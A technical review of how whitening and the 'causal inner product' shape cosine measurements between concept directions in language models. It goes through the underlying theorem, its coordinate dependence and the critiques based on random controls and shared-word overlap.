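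Ordinary training settings also alter the geometry. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) finds that larger batches consistently raise effective rank, a measure of how many directions are in use, without guaranteeing better performance. Lowering weight decay, which controls how strongly training shrinks the weights, substantially reduces effective rank but affects performance inconsistently. If models differ in these settings, a correlation between their geometry and performance may reflect the settings rather than any benefit of isotropy.

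## Deriving the causal inner product as a whitening step

Two models can make identical predictions and still have different cosines between their vectors. Take any invertible matrix A and any vector β, and replace every unembedding vector and context embedding as follows:

γ(y) → Aγ(y) + β

λ(x) → A⁻ᵀλ(x)

Here A⁻ᵀ is the inverse of A's transpose. The logit of token y becomes λ(x)ᵀγ(y) + λ(x)ᵀA⁻¹β. The extra term is the same for every token, so the probabilities don't change. But the dot product of two unembedding differences p and q changes from pᵀq to pᵀAᵀAq. Unless A only rotates, reflects or uniformly scales the space, some cosines change too. The training loss depends on the vectors only through the probabilities, so, as Park and colleagues point out, it doesn't determine the cosines.

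In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) demonstrated the effect in small image classifiers by multiplying a hidden layer by an invertible matrix and the next layer's weights by its inverse. In a network that classifies handwritten digits, every prediction stayed the same, but the cosines between hidden states changed by 0.13 on average. Each image's ten nearest neighbours before and after the transformation had an average Jaccard overlap (shared entries divided by all distinct entries) of 0.72. Cain concludes that about 28% of the neighbours changed, but two lists of ten with that overlap share about 8.4 entries, so the figure is closer to 16%. In a second network, trained on colour photographs, the cosines changed by 0.05 and the overlap was again 0.72.

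Park and colleagues respond by choosing an inner product for a stated reason: concepts that can vary freely of each other should be orthogonal.

### Two vectors for each concept

Two concepts are causally separable if words can take every combination of their values. Language and gender are separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not separable because a word can't undergo both changes at once.

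Each concept W has a direction among the unembedding vectors, written γ̄_W. For gender, γ("queen") − γ("king") and γ("reine") − γ("roi") should both be positive multiples of it. W also has a direction among the context embeddings, λ̄_W, which changes the concept when added to a context. Adding cλ̄_W raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by

c · λ̄_Wᵀ(γ("queen") − γ("king"))

and the log-odds of "roi" over "king" by the same expression with "roi" in place of "queen". A displacement that changes gender but not language therefore has to satisfy λ̄_Wᵀγ̄_W > 0 and λ̄_Wᵀγ̄_Z = 0, where Z is language or any other concept separable from W.

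A causal inner product is a symmetric positive definite matrix M for which γ̄_WᵀMγ̄_Z = 0 whenever W and Z are separable. The vector Mγ̄_W satisfies both conditions on λ̄_W. If there are enough separable concepts to span the space, it is the only direction that does, so λ̄_W equals Mγ̄_W up to length. Multiplying a difference between words by M therefore gives a steering vector.

All of this depends on finding suitable word pairs. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, object that "king" and "queen" also differ in their first letter and in their rank in a deck of cards, and that no pair of single tokens expresses truthfulness. Averaging over many pairs reduces the ambiguity but doesn't help with truthfulness, which has no pairs to average.

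### Theorem 3.4, line by line

Finding M directly would require measuring thousands of concepts. Theorem 3.4 in Park and colleagues' paper instead expresses M using the covariance of the unembedding vectors. The theorem assumes that a causal inner product exists and that the d-dimensional space has d mutually separable concepts whose directions form a basis.

Scale each of these directions so that γ̄ᵀMγ̄ = 1, and make them the columns of a matrix G. Since they are orthogonal under M,

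GᵀMG = I, and therefore M⁻¹ = GGᵀ

The next line needs an assumption about words. Draw a token uniformly at random from the vocabulary, and compute its scores λ̄_Wᵀγ and λ̄_Zᵀγ for two separable concepts. Park and colleagues assume that the scores are independent: learning that a random word is French reveals little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. The proof needs only zero correlation. Since λ̄ = Mγ̄, zero correlation between every pair of scores means that

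GᵀM Cov(γ) MG = D⁻¹

for some diagonal matrix D with positive entries. The first line implies GᵀM = G⁻¹ and MG = G⁻ᵀ, and substituting these gives

Cov(γ) = GD⁻¹Gᵀ

If D is the identity, the right side is GGᵀ, which equals M⁻¹. So

M = Cov(γ)⁻¹

This is whitening: pᵀCov(γ)⁻¹q is the ordinary dot product of p and q after whitening with the statistics of the unembedding vectors.

The argument does not require D to be the identity. Each diagonal entry of D⁻¹ is the variance of one concept's score across the vocabulary, so D = I means that every concept varies equally once its direction has unit length. Park and colleagues say they have no principle for choosing D. A symmetric matrix M has d(d + 1)/2 free entries, and making d directions orthogonal fixes d(d − 1)/2 of them, leaving d free. LLaMA-2 7B has d = 4,096, so whitening is one member of a family with 4,096 free parameters.

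The uniform draw matters because separable concepts may well be correlated in running text, as Park and colleagues note. For example, French text might mention men more often than English text does. But a vocabulary isn't neutral either, because it contains fragments, punctuation and capitalised duplicates, and its mix of languages depends on the text used to build it.

Park and colleagues also report a sanity check, in which they plotted the scores of all 32,000 LLaMA-2 tokens and found them uncorrelated for separable concepts. This can't count as separate evidence for the assumption. With λ̄ = Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄, the covariance between two concepts' scores is

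γ̄_WᵀCov(γ)⁻¹ Cov(γ) Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄_Z = γ̄_WᵀCov(γ)⁻¹γ̄_Z

which is the causal inner product itself. The correlation in the plot and the causal cosine between the concepts are the same number.

### An example in two dimensions

Suppose that Cov(γ) is diag(100, 1), so the unembedding vectors have a variance of 100 horizontally and 1 vertically. Two concepts have the directions u = (10, 1) and v = (10, −1). Their ordinary cosine is

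(100 − 1) / (100 + 1) ≈ 0.98

Whitening divides the first coordinate by 10 and leaves the second unchanged, which turns the directions into (1, 1) and (1, −1), so their causal cosine is 0. The two concepts looked nearly identical before whitening because both directions have a large component along the axis where words differ most.

The steering vector for the first concept is Cov(γ)⁻¹u = (0.1, 1). Its dot product with u is 2 and its dot product with v is 0, so adding it to a context embedding changes only the first concept's log-odds. Adding u instead would shift the two concepts' log-odds by 101 and 99. The word direction and the steering vector for the same concept have an ordinary cosine of 0.2.

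A different choice of D keeps u and v orthogonal but changes other angles. With D = diag(1/4, 1), a difference along the first concept counts as twice as long as it did before, and M becomes

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| **First row** | 0.025 | 0.15 |
| **Second row** | 0.15 | 2.5 |

The product uᵀMv is still 0. But the causal cosine between the horizontal and vertical axes, which are mixtures of the two concepts, rises from 0 under whitening to 0.6. The steering vector Mu is (0.4, 4), which points in the same direction as (0.1, 1).

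In general, for each of the d concepts in the theorem, Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄ is a positive multiple of Mγ̄, whatever D is. The choice of D therefore doesn't affect these concepts' steering directions or their orthogonality. It does affect cosines that are not supposed to be zero, such as the one between English-to-French and French-to-German. A reported causal cosine of 0.6 between two related concepts thus depends on the choice of D, which the theory leaves open.

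### Which matrix goes with which vector

Unembedding differences and displacements of context embeddings are both lists of d numbers, but they need different matrices. Under the change of coordinates at the start, an unembedding difference p becomes Ap, a displacement δ of a context embedding becomes A⁻ᵀδ, and Cov(γ) becomes A Cov(γ) Aᵀ. Only one of Cov(γ) and its inverse leaves the result unchanged in each case:

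| Vectors | Invariant product | Squared length |
|---|---|---|
| Two unembedding differences p, q | pᵀCov(γ)⁻¹q | Size relative to the vocabulary's spread in that direction |
| Two context displacements δ, ε | δᵀCov(γ)ε | Variance across the vocabulary of the logit changes that δ causes |
| One of each | δᵀp | Not applicable |

Adding δ to a context embedding changes the logit of token y by δᵀγ(y). For the second row, the cosine between δ and ε computed with Cov(γ) is therefore the correlation, over all tokens, between the logit changes that the two displacements cause. The product in the third row is the change that δ causes in the difference between two logits, and it needs no matrix.

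The formula λ̄ = Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄ connects the first two rows. Substituting it into λ̄_WᵀCov(γ)λ̄_Z gives γ̄_WᵀCov(γ)⁻¹γ̄_Z, so two concepts have the same causal cosine in either space.

For steering vectors, using Cov(γ)⁻¹ instead of Cov(γ) can be worse than using no matrix. In the example, the steering vectors (0.1, 1) and (0.1, −1) have a cosine of 0 with Cov(γ), −0.98 with no matrix and −0.9998 with Cov(γ)⁻¹.

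Published methods broadly follow the rule. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) multiplies unembedding vectors by Cov(γ)^(−1/2) before taking dot products. Nguyen and Leng multiply differences δ between activations by Cov(γ)^(1/2), which gives the squared length δᵀCov(γ)δ. They call this a whitening map, but it is the inverse of the map that whitens the unembedding vectors, and it stretches high-variance directions instead of low-variance ones. They also define it for activations from any layer, although the derivation covers only the last layer.

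A linear probe w on context embeddings transforms like an unembedding vector, because its score wᵀλ(x) stays the same under a change of coordinates only if w becomes Aw. Yao and colleagues prove that, in two or more dimensions, the only rule that converts probes into displacements consistently under every invertible change of coordinates sends every probe to zero. A useful conversion therefore requires an inner product, and Cov(γ)⁻¹ defines one.

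The link between the two spaces may also explain an initially surprising result in *Concepts Whisper* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026), another version of the study that supplied the condition numbers quoted earlier. The paper measured where concept directions lie in the spectrum of the unembedding vectors. A direction scores 0 if its squared length is spread in proportion to the variance, and negative if more of it lies in low-variance directions. Differences between last-layer activations averaged −0.28 over 17 models, whereas differences between unembedding vectors averaged +0.09 over 11. Acharya and colleagues suggest that the model rotates concepts into low-variance directions as it processes text.

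At the last layer, λ̄ = Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄ predicts a contrast of this kind, because it divides each component of γ̄ by the variance in that direction. In the example, u has 99% of its squared length along the high-variance axis, while its steering vector has 1%. The formula can't explain the negative scores in earlier layers. The study's probe results are also inconclusive, because their scores of −0.17 and −0.19 fall within the range for random directions, −0.16 to −0.28.

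### The geometry around one context

Cov(γ) gives every token equal weight, but in most contexts a model considers only a few tokens likely. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, a follow-up by the original three authors and Todd Nief, derive a geometry from the model's probabilities in each context. For a small displacement δ, the KL divergence between the old and new predictions is approximately

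½ δᵀ Cov[γ | λ] δ

where Cov[γ | λ] is the covariance of the unembedding vectors when each token counts in proportion to its probability in that context.

If λ is the zero vector, every logit is 0, all tokens are equally likely, and Cov[γ | λ] equals Cov(γ). The causal inner product therefore matches the local geometry exactly at a context embedding of zero, where the model has no idea what comes next. At the other extreme, suppose that only tokens a and b are possible, with probabilities p and 1 − p. The covariance is then

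p(1 − p)(γ(a) − γ(b))(γ(a) − γ(b))ᵀ

and a small displacement at right angles to γ(a) − γ(b) has almost no effect on the predictions, however much Cov(γ) says it should.

*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) extended the formula to earlier layers. If J is the matrix of derivatives of the last hidden state with respect to an earlier one, the covariance becomes JᵀCov[γ | λ]J. Picozzi tested this on 99 combinations of model, layer and prompt, covering 11 models. The measured KL divergence was between 0.95 and 1.22 times the prediction, with a median ratio of 1.000 and no fitted parameters. Calculus would lead us to expect such close agreement for small enough steps. The result confirms the formula but doesn't show that the geometry matches human concepts.

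Park, Nief and colleagues use the local covariance for steering. Given a probe β_W, they take small steps Δλ that solve

Cov[γ | λ] Δλ = εβ_W

for a small number ε, and recompute the covariance after each step. This is λ̄ = Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄ with the context's own covariance in place of the uniform one. They prove that the resulting path reaches any given probe score with the smallest possible KL divergence from the original predictions, where such a minimum exists.

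In Gemma-3-4B, they steered verbs towards the third person in a context where "maintain" and "operate" were likely. Adding the unchanged probe vector raised the probability of the unrelated token "to", while their method moved probability to "maintains" and "operates". The experiment compared their method only with the unchanged probe vector, so it doesn't show how well the fixed matrix Cov(γ)⁻¹ would have done.

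They also identify a limit of the original theory, which keeps particular log-odds fixed but not the rest of the distribution. For example, a causal steering vector can leave the log-odds of "King" over "king" unchanged, but the probabilities of both words can still fall if a third word's logit rises.

### Centering, weighting and ridge terms

Theorem 3.4 requires the centered covariance, but Acharya and colleagues used the uncentered average of γγᵀ, which equals the covariance plus μμᵀ. In whitened coordinates, the two versions differ only along m = Cov(γ)^(−1/2)μ, where the uncentered version divides components by √(1 + ‖m‖²). With thousands of dimensions, this should barely affect most pairs of concepts. Centering changed Acharya and colleagues' average score only from −0.275 to −0.288.

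Weighting tokens by frequency had a larger effect, moving the same score from −0.275 to −0.350. Yokoi, Kurita and colleagues (2024), in *Zipfian Whitening*, argue that such weighting is the correct way to whiten word vectors. In large English corpora, "the" makes up about 5.9% of the text and is over a million times as common as "isotropy", but an ordinary mean counts both words once. Their method replaces both averages in whitening with weighted ones:

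μ = [sum over words w of p(w) v(w)]

Σ = [sum over words w of p(w) (v(w) − μ)(v(w) − μ)ᵀ]

Here v(w) is the vector of word w and p(w) its frequency. They tested the method on STS-B, a benchmark of sentence pairs with human similarity ratings (scores are out of 100):

| Vectors | Unprocessed | Whitened, equal weights | Whitened, frequency weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 46.17 | 52.21 | 66.92 |
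| word2vec | 56.98 | 56.03 | 66.50 |
| BERT | 63.75 | 60.53 | 64.91 |
| RoBERTa | 60.75 | 61.31 | 65.59 |

The gain is large for static vectors, where frequency-weighted whitening also beat Mu and Viswanath's removal of top components (54.28 for GloVe). For BERT and RoBERTa, whitening a sample of hidden states from ordinary text already weights words by frequency, because common words occur more often in the sample. Yokoi and colleagues had to scale each hidden state down by its word's frequency to weight words equally.

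They also found that an evenness score for the covariance spectrum had a rank correlation of 0.90 with STS-B performance when weighted by frequency, but −0.21 when unweighted. The comparison included already corrected vectors, and frequency-weighted whitening maximises the weighted score by construction, so the correlation partly repeats the result in the table.

These results concern sentence similarity, so they don't show which weights the causal inner product needs. The assumption in Theorem 3.4 is about uniform draws, so the theorem as stated requires equal weights. If separable concepts were also uncorrelated under frequency weights, the same proof would work with the weighted covariance, and the two matrices would belong to the same family with different D. Both would make the same concepts orthogonal, but other cosines would differ.

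A separate argument for frequency weights applies if the aim is to measure effects on predictions. Suppose a model's average predicted probability for each token equals that token's frequency. The frequency-weighted covariance is then the average of Cov[γ | λ(x)] over contexts, plus the covariance across contexts of the model's mean predicted vector, E[γ | λ(x)]. It therefore reflects the contexts the model encounters, whereas the uniform covariance corresponds to a context in which "the" and "isotropy" are equally likely.

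However, a few words dominate the weighted covariance. In a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a token with the frequency of "the" counts about 1,900 times as much as it would under equal weights. The effective number of words, 1 divided by the sum of the squared frequencies, can't exceed about 290. That may be enough for static vectors with a few hundred dimensions, but in a space of 4,096 dimensions many directions will have tiny variances, which whitening inflates.

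A ridge term limits the inflation by adding a constant τ to every variance. It also moves the result back towards the ordinary cosine, since Cov(γ) + τI is nearly a multiple of the identity when τ is large. In the two-dimensional example, the cosine between u and v changes as follows:

| Ridge term τ | Cosine |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.82 |
| No whitening | 0.98 |

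Acharya and colleagues used τ = 0.1 by default. The strength of this ridge term depends on the scale of the vectors. Multiplying every unembedding vector by 10 leaves ordinary cosines unchanged but multiplies the variances by 100, so the same ridge term becomes a hundredth as large relative to them. A ridge term is easier to interpret when expressed as a fraction of the average variance.

The effect of whitening also depends on the choice of tokens. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) whitened Gemma's full vocabulary, then selected words that appear in WordNet, a dictionary-like database. The selected vectors don't generally have equal variance in every direction, because whitening guarantees that only for the full vocabulary. The paper also repeated its analysis with centered but unwhitened vectors, which helps show how much the result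 depends on whitening.

### How much whitening amplifies weak directions

Whitening amplifies the weakest direction relative to the strongest by the square root of the condition number. This factor is 10 in the two-dimensional example, and about 126 for Qwen3-8B, 158 for Llama-3.2-3B and 400 for Gemma-2-9B.

Because of these factors, small estimation errors can have large effects. Researchers estimate a concept direction by averaging differences over a limited number of word pairs, so the estimate contains some error in every direction. In Mistral-7B, an error along the weakest direction becomes as large after whitening as a component along the strongest direction that was 533 times larger before whitening.

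*Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* (2026) describes the combined effect of many weak directions in CLIP, a model that embeds images and text in one space. Before whitening, the top 95 of 768 directions held 66% of the squared length of its image embeddings. Whitening gives each direction an equal share, so afterwards they held 12% (95/768). Comparisons between whitened embeddings therefore depend mostly on the other 673 directions, however weak they were before.

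### What a cosine claim has to specify

Cain argues that researchers should use quantities that don't depend on the choice of coordinates, or state which coordinates they chose. Whitening is one such choice. Yao and colleagues go further and ask researchers to specify, for every claim about representations, the group of transformations under which it holds. At a minimum, they require a claim about a model to hold under any transformation that the architecture can implement without changing the model's outputs.

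Ordinary cosines between unembedding differences fail this requirement in many models. If the input and output embeddings are untied, one can divide the final normalisation's scaling factor and any bias for coordinate i by 10, then multiply coordinate i of every unembedding vector by 10. This changes the cosines but not the outputs. In the two-dimensional example, the reverse edit, which divides the first coordinate of every unembedding vector by 10, changes the ordinary cosine between the two concepts from 0.98 to 0.

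The same test separates the versions of the causal inner product:

| Matrix used for unembedding differences | Survives any invertible A | Survives adding β |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary cosine) | No | Yes |
| Inverse covariance, equal weights | Yes | Yes |
| Inverse covariance, frequency weights | Yes | Yes |
| Inverse of the uncentered average of γγᵀ | Yes | No |
| Inverse covariance with a fixed ridge term | No | Yes |

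The test rules out the uncentered version and the fixed ridge term as exact properties of a model's function, though both may be good approximations. It can't distinguish between equal and frequency weights. It also can't determine D, because every member of the family in Theorem 3.4 passes if its concept directions change along with the coordinates. A meaningful cosine must stay the same when the coordinates change, but staying the same isn't enough to make it reflect meaning.

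The case against ordinary cosines is weaker for models with tied embeddings, such as Gemma, which use the same vectors for input and output. Rescaling one coordinate or adding β would generally change Gemma's predictions. Park and colleagues suggest that, for this reason, the origin of Gemma's unembedding space may be meaningful. If so, centering could discard information that the model uses as input, even though its output layer ignores it.

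Another objection is that training produces one particular set of weights, whose angles are facts about that model. Yao and colleagues accept this but say researchers must then show that the angles are stable across training runs before drawing broader conclusions. Optimisers such as Adam favour particular axes, so trained coordinates may not be arbitrary even though the loss permits others. Cain's experiments show how much cosines can change under a deliberately chosen transformation, not how much they vary between training runs.

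Picozzi compared ten separately trained models by measuring the distances between each model's next-token predictions in a shared set of contexts, then checking whether different models ranked the pairs of contexts in the same order. The average rank correlation between models was 0.88 for these distances and 0.62 for distances between hidden states in the middle layers. Though lower, the agreement between hidden states was still far higher than it would be if their coordinates were picked at random from all those that give the same predictions.

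## Angles between concepts tested against random controls

If two concepts can vary independently, the causal inner product should put their directions at right angles. After whitening, most concept directions in language models are nearly perpendicular, but so are most pairs of random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions. The angles are therefore evidence about meaning only if they differ from the angles between meaningless concepts.

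### Heatmaps for 27 concepts

Park and colleagues measured the angles between 27 concepts, using a list of 4 to 63 word pairs for each. Twenty-two concepts came from a standard set of analogies, such as the third person singular ("accept" and "accepts"). Four were language pairs, such as English-to-French, and one contrasted common words with rarer synonyms ("bad" and "terrible"). They averaged the vector differences between paired words in each list to get the concept's direction. They then plotted heatmaps of the absolute cosine for all 351 pairs of concepts, once with the ordinary inner product and once with an inner product defined by the inverse covariance of the unembedding vectors.

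They first checked that the directions exist. For each word pair, they estimated the direction from the other pairs in its list and measured how well the remaining pair lined up with it. In 26 of the 27 lists, the pairs lined up much better than 100,000 random word pairs did. The exception was thing-to-part ("bus" and "seats"). Leaving out the tested pair matters because each of n unrelated pairs still has a cosine of about 1/√n with their average. For a list of 11 pairs, such as male-to-female, that would be 0.30.

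In LLaMA-2-7B, most of the separable concepts were nearly orthogonal even under the ordinary inner product. This surprised Park and colleagues, who suggest that initialisation or some side effect of training left the unembedding vectors with roughly equal variance in all directions. However, the frequent-to-infrequent direction had high ordinary cosines with many concepts that should be independent of it, and whitening made those cosines much smaller. Whitening also raised the low cosines of English-to-French with French-to-German and French-to-Spanish, but left English-to-French nearly orthogonal to German-to-Spanish.

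In Gemma-2B, the ordinary cosines did not reflect the concepts' meanings, but after whitening, most separable concepts were again close to right angles. Park and colleagues suggest that the ordinary cosines may have failed because tied embeddings could give Gemma a meaningful origin. The origin can't be the direct cause, because concept directions are averages of differences between vectors, and moving the origin doesn't change those differences. Unequal variance is a likelier explanation because it does affect the cosines between differences.

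### The chance level

The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. That standard deviation is 0.022 for Gemma-2B (d = 2,048) and 0.016 for LLaMA-2-7B (d = 4,096). Among 351 pairs of random directions in LLaMA-2's space, nearly all would have an absolute cosine below 0.05 and would look exactly orthogonal on a colour scale from 0 to 1.

These figures assume equal variance in every direction. If the covariance spectrum s₁, …, s_d is uneven, the typical (root-mean-square) cosine between two random vectors with mean zero is about

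√(s₁² + … + s_d²) / (s₁ + … + s_d) = 1/√k

where k is the effective number of directions behind IsoScore. The formula also applies to differences between random words, because the mean cancels. If k is 100, the chance level is 0.1. Whitening raises k to d, which in Gemma-2B's space would lower the chance level from 0.1 to 0.022, whatever the words mean.

Whitening would therefore produce some of the improvement in Gemma's heatmap even with arbitrary lists of words. The formula also fits LLaMA-2, because whitening changes little if the variances are already nearly equal. The 27-concept study lacks the controls that a fair comparison needs for each heatmap, such as random vectors with the same covariance spectrum (a matched-spectrum test) or the real vectors with their words shuffled.

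Whitening can also hide real relationships between concepts. *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* found that in CLIP's image embeddings, directions that were weak before whitening hold most of the squared length afterwards. If two concepts resemble each other mainly along a few strong directions, whitening will shrink their cosine towards the chance level.

The steering results from the same study do not test the angles separately. Park and colleagues took 15 contexts in which "king" should come next, such as "Long live the", and added the gender vector to each context embedding. The log-odds of "queen" over "king" rose, while those of "King" over "king" stayed about the same. Each change equals the whitened dot product between the gender direction and the difference between the two word vectors, multiplied by the step size, so it is the same in all 15 contexts. A random vector would also leave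 the log-odds of "King" over "king" almost unchanged, so only the rise for "queen" distinguishes the gender vector from a random one.

### Invented categories and untrained models

The main dispute concerns a follow-up study, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, in which Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) extended the method from word pairs to categories such as "animal" and "mammal", each with its own vector in the whitened space. Steering towards animal words in general shouldn't favour mammals over birds, so they predicted that the vector for "animal" would be perpendicular to the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal". They also predicted that the vectors for sibling categories such as mammal, bird and fish would form the corners of a simplex (a triangle for three categories, a tetrahedron for four).

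In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue that whitening in a high-dimensional space produces these results for almost any concepts. They ran the published code on five invented categories, each a list of around 100 unrelated objects. One list in an earlier version of the critique, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, begins with "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus" and "submarine". The nonsense categories showed the same right angles and simplices as the real animal categories. The animal categories also showed them when random numbers replaced the model's trained unembedding vectors.

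The simplices are the easiest result to explain. Three vectors form a triangle unless their endpoints lie on one line, and four form a tetrahedron unless their endpoints lie in one plane, which is very unlikely in 2,048 dimensions. One reader of the earlier version drew random tokens from Gemma's vocabulary and also got simplices, though their corners were closer to the centre than those of the animal categories. The size of a simplex may therefore carry information that its shape does not.

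For the right angles, Golechha and colleagues start with a vocabulary that has no more tokens than the space has dimensions. Whitening can then make all the token vectors orthogonal. Suppose that six tokens have orthogonal vectors of squared length L, and that an invented category contains the first three. If the category's vector is the average of its members' vectors, then

- its squared length is 3L/9 = L/3
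- its dot product with the first token's vector is also L/3

Subtracting one from the other gives zero, so the category's vector is perpendicular to the difference between the first token and the category. This is the predicted relation between a parent and a child, and it holds for any choice of three tokens. (Golechha and colleagues add the three vectors instead of averaging them, which breaks the relation.)

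Real models have far more tokens than dimensions (about 256,000 and 2,048 in Gemma-2B), so whitening can't make all their token vectors orthogonal. Golechha and colleagues argue that the relations should still hold to within about 1/√d, because most pairs of vectors in such a space are nearly orthogonal anyway. They say cosines would have to be clearly smaller than that to count as evidence.

This standard is too strict for almost any result to meet, because estimation error alone could give two truly orthogonal concepts a cosine of about 0.02. It is more useful to look for large cosines where a theory predicts them and to check that they disappear when the words lose their meaning.

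### Joy and sadness

The critique also tested emotions, and one plot seemed to show that "joy" and "sadness" are orthogonal, although one might expect opposites to have a negative cosine. Kiho Park, the first author of both studies, replied in the comments on *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* that the plot used the vectors for "sadness" and for all emotions, and never estimated one for "joy". With the critics' own word lists, Park found a cosine of 0.22 between "sadness" and "joy", about ten times the chance level. The cosine between "sadness" and "sadness" minus "joy" was 0.68, which contradicts the right angle described in the plot's caption.

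The 0.22 is the informative figure. The second figure is weaker evidence of a relationship than it looks, because "sadness" appears on both sides of the comparison, so even two orthogonal vectors of equal length would give 0.71.

According to the critics, the original study also argued that joy and sadness are causally separable, since some contexts should make both "sad" and "joy" more likely. For example, "She was overcome with" raises the probability of many emotion words. On this view, there is no reason to expect a negative cosine. The hierarchical theory predicts a positive one, because both categories share a component for emotion, just as "mammal" and "bird" share one for "animal".

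Under the theory, subtracting the joy vector shouldn't make a text sad, because a text without joy could be about anything. The theory's vector for turning joy into sadness is "sadness" minus "joy". The critics were still concerned about steering because subtracting joy won't produce sadness if the two aren't opposite directions.

### Shuffled words in the hierarchy study

Park conceded that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines, and the second version of the hierarchy study added them. Park and colleagues took 593 noun and 364 verb categories from WordNet, each with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. As a control, they randomly reassigned the unembedding vectors to different words. This leaves the cloud of vectors and the sizes of the categories unchanged but makes every category meaningless. The noun categories gave these results:

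| Test | Real vectors | Shuffled vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Projection of new words onto their category's vector (1 is a perfect match) | Near 1 | Near 0 |
| Cosine between sibling categories | Follows the WordNet hierarchy | Near 0 |
| Cosine between a parent and child minus parent, all words | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| The same cosine, separate samples of words | Near 0 | About −0.2 |

The first two rows are strong evidence that the vectors encode meaning, and neither result depends on a cosine being close to zero. Park and colleagues estimated each category's vector from 70% of its words, and the other 30% projected onto it as predicted. Sibling categories such as "mammal" and "bird" don't share words the way a parent and child category do, so the similarity that disappears after shuffling must come from the model.

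The third row confirms part of the critique, because the predicted right angle appeared even for shuffled words. Park and colleagues explain this in much the same way as Golechha and colleagues. Every word in a child category also belongs to its parent, and this overlap is enough to create the right angle.

To break the overlap, they sampled 70% of the words separately for each category. The real vectors stayed orthogonal, but the cosine for the shuffled ones moved to about −0.2. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the parent has N words whose vectors are orthogonal and have squared length L. The expected dot product between the parent's and child's averages is still L/N, but the parent's average now covers only 0.7N words, so its squared length rises to L/(0.7N). If the child has half of the parent's words, the resulting cosine is −0.24.

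The real vectors avoid this shift because the words in a category share a component that dominates the average whichever words are sampled. The control therefore shows that categories such as "animal" have their own component. It is weaker evidence that the model arranges these components at right angles, because if "animal" and "mammal" each added an independent random direction to their words' vectors, the high dimensionality would make those directions nearly perpendicular anyway.

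Another control replaced each category's parent with a random category, which moved the cosine far from 0. Park and colleagues take this as evidence that high dimensionality doesn't explain the right angles. But the parent's vector appears on both sides of this comparison too. If the child and the random parent are orthogonal and equally long, the cosine is −0.71. The control shows that the hierarchical relation doesn't hold for arbitrary pairs of categories, but shuffling the words is a harder test because it preserves the overlap.

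Whitening matters for the relation. When Park and colleagues centered the vectors without whitening them, the cosines between parents and child-minus-parent differences were no longer close to 0. Results were largely the same for LLaMA-3-8B and Gemma.

They also calculated how steering would change the logits. A unit step from "plant" towards "animal" raised the logits of animal words relative to plant words by 5.13 on average. The same step changed the logit difference between reptile and mammal words by only −0.06 on average, but with a standard deviation of 1.22 across word pairs. A change of 1.22 multiplies the odds between two words by about 3.4. A random unit step would give a standard deviation of about 1.41, because whitening gives every direction a variance of 1 and the difference between two random words therefore has a variance of 2. The mammal–reptile contrast is stable on average,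 but individual word pairs shift almost as much as they would under a random step.

### Concepts that share words

The heatmaps for the 27 concepts have a clear block pattern. The first ten concepts, which all involve verbs, have relatively high whitened cosines with one another, and so do the language pairs. Park and colleagues attribute this to similar meanings, but a simpler possible reason is that the lists share words. This explanation comes from the following calculation, which neither they nor their critics make.

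Suppose that all token vectors are orthogonal and have the same squared length L, so that no two words are related in any way. For three words a, b and c, the differences b − a and c − a have a dot product of L, because only a appears in both. Each difference has a squared length of 2L. Their cosine is

L / 2L = ½

If the shared word comes second in one pair and first in the other, as "avril" does in English-to-French and French-to-German, the cosine is −½. The heatmaps show absolute values, so ½ and −½ both appear as ½, which is more than 30 times the chance level in LLaMA-2-7B.

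Averaging over more word pairs doesn't remove the effect. If two concepts have lists of n and m pairs with s words in common, and no word occurs twice in a list, the absolute cosine is

s / (2√(nm))

provided that the shared words all fall on the same side of each list. When every pair in two equally long lists shares a word, the cosine is ½ however long the lists are. The published list lengths give the maximum effect for some of the concepts:

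| Concepts | Word pairs | Largest cosine from shared words |
|---|---|---|
| Verb to third person; verb to "-ing" form | 32 and 31 | 0.49 |
| Verb to third person; verb to past tense | 32 and 47 | 0.41 |
| Adjective to comparative; adjective to superlative | 19 and 9 | 0.34 |
| English-to-French; French-to-German | 46 and 35 | 0.44 |
| French-to-German; French-to-Spanish | 35 and 35 | 0.50 |
| French-to-German; German-to-Spanish | 35 and 22 | 0.40 |

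The actual overlap is probably smaller, but the published examples show some. "Accept" begins a pair in both the third-person and past-tense lists, and "bad" begins one in the comparative, superlative and frequency lists. A single shared word has little effect in long lists, and would add only about 0.02 for the comparative and frequency lists, which have 19 and 32 pairs.

Shared words could account for much of the block pattern. They would also explain why English-to-French is nearly orthogonal to German-to-Spanish but not to the other two language pairs, which both involve French. Park and colleagues treat the higher cosines between language pairs as a benefit of whitening. But whitening tends to make token vectors more equal in length and closer to orthogonal, which would move these cosines towards the values in the table even if the words had no meaning.

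The pattern doesn't show which explanation is right. Six of the verb concepts each compare two of four verb forms (base, third person, "-ing" and past tense). Of the 15 pairs of these concepts, 12 share a form, and the shared-word calculation predicts high cosines for those 12 and zero for the other three. But the prediction would be the same if the model had one direction for each form, with all four equally long and orthogonal to each other. Using different verbs for each concept would distinguish the explanations, because cosines that came only from shared words should then fall to the chance level.

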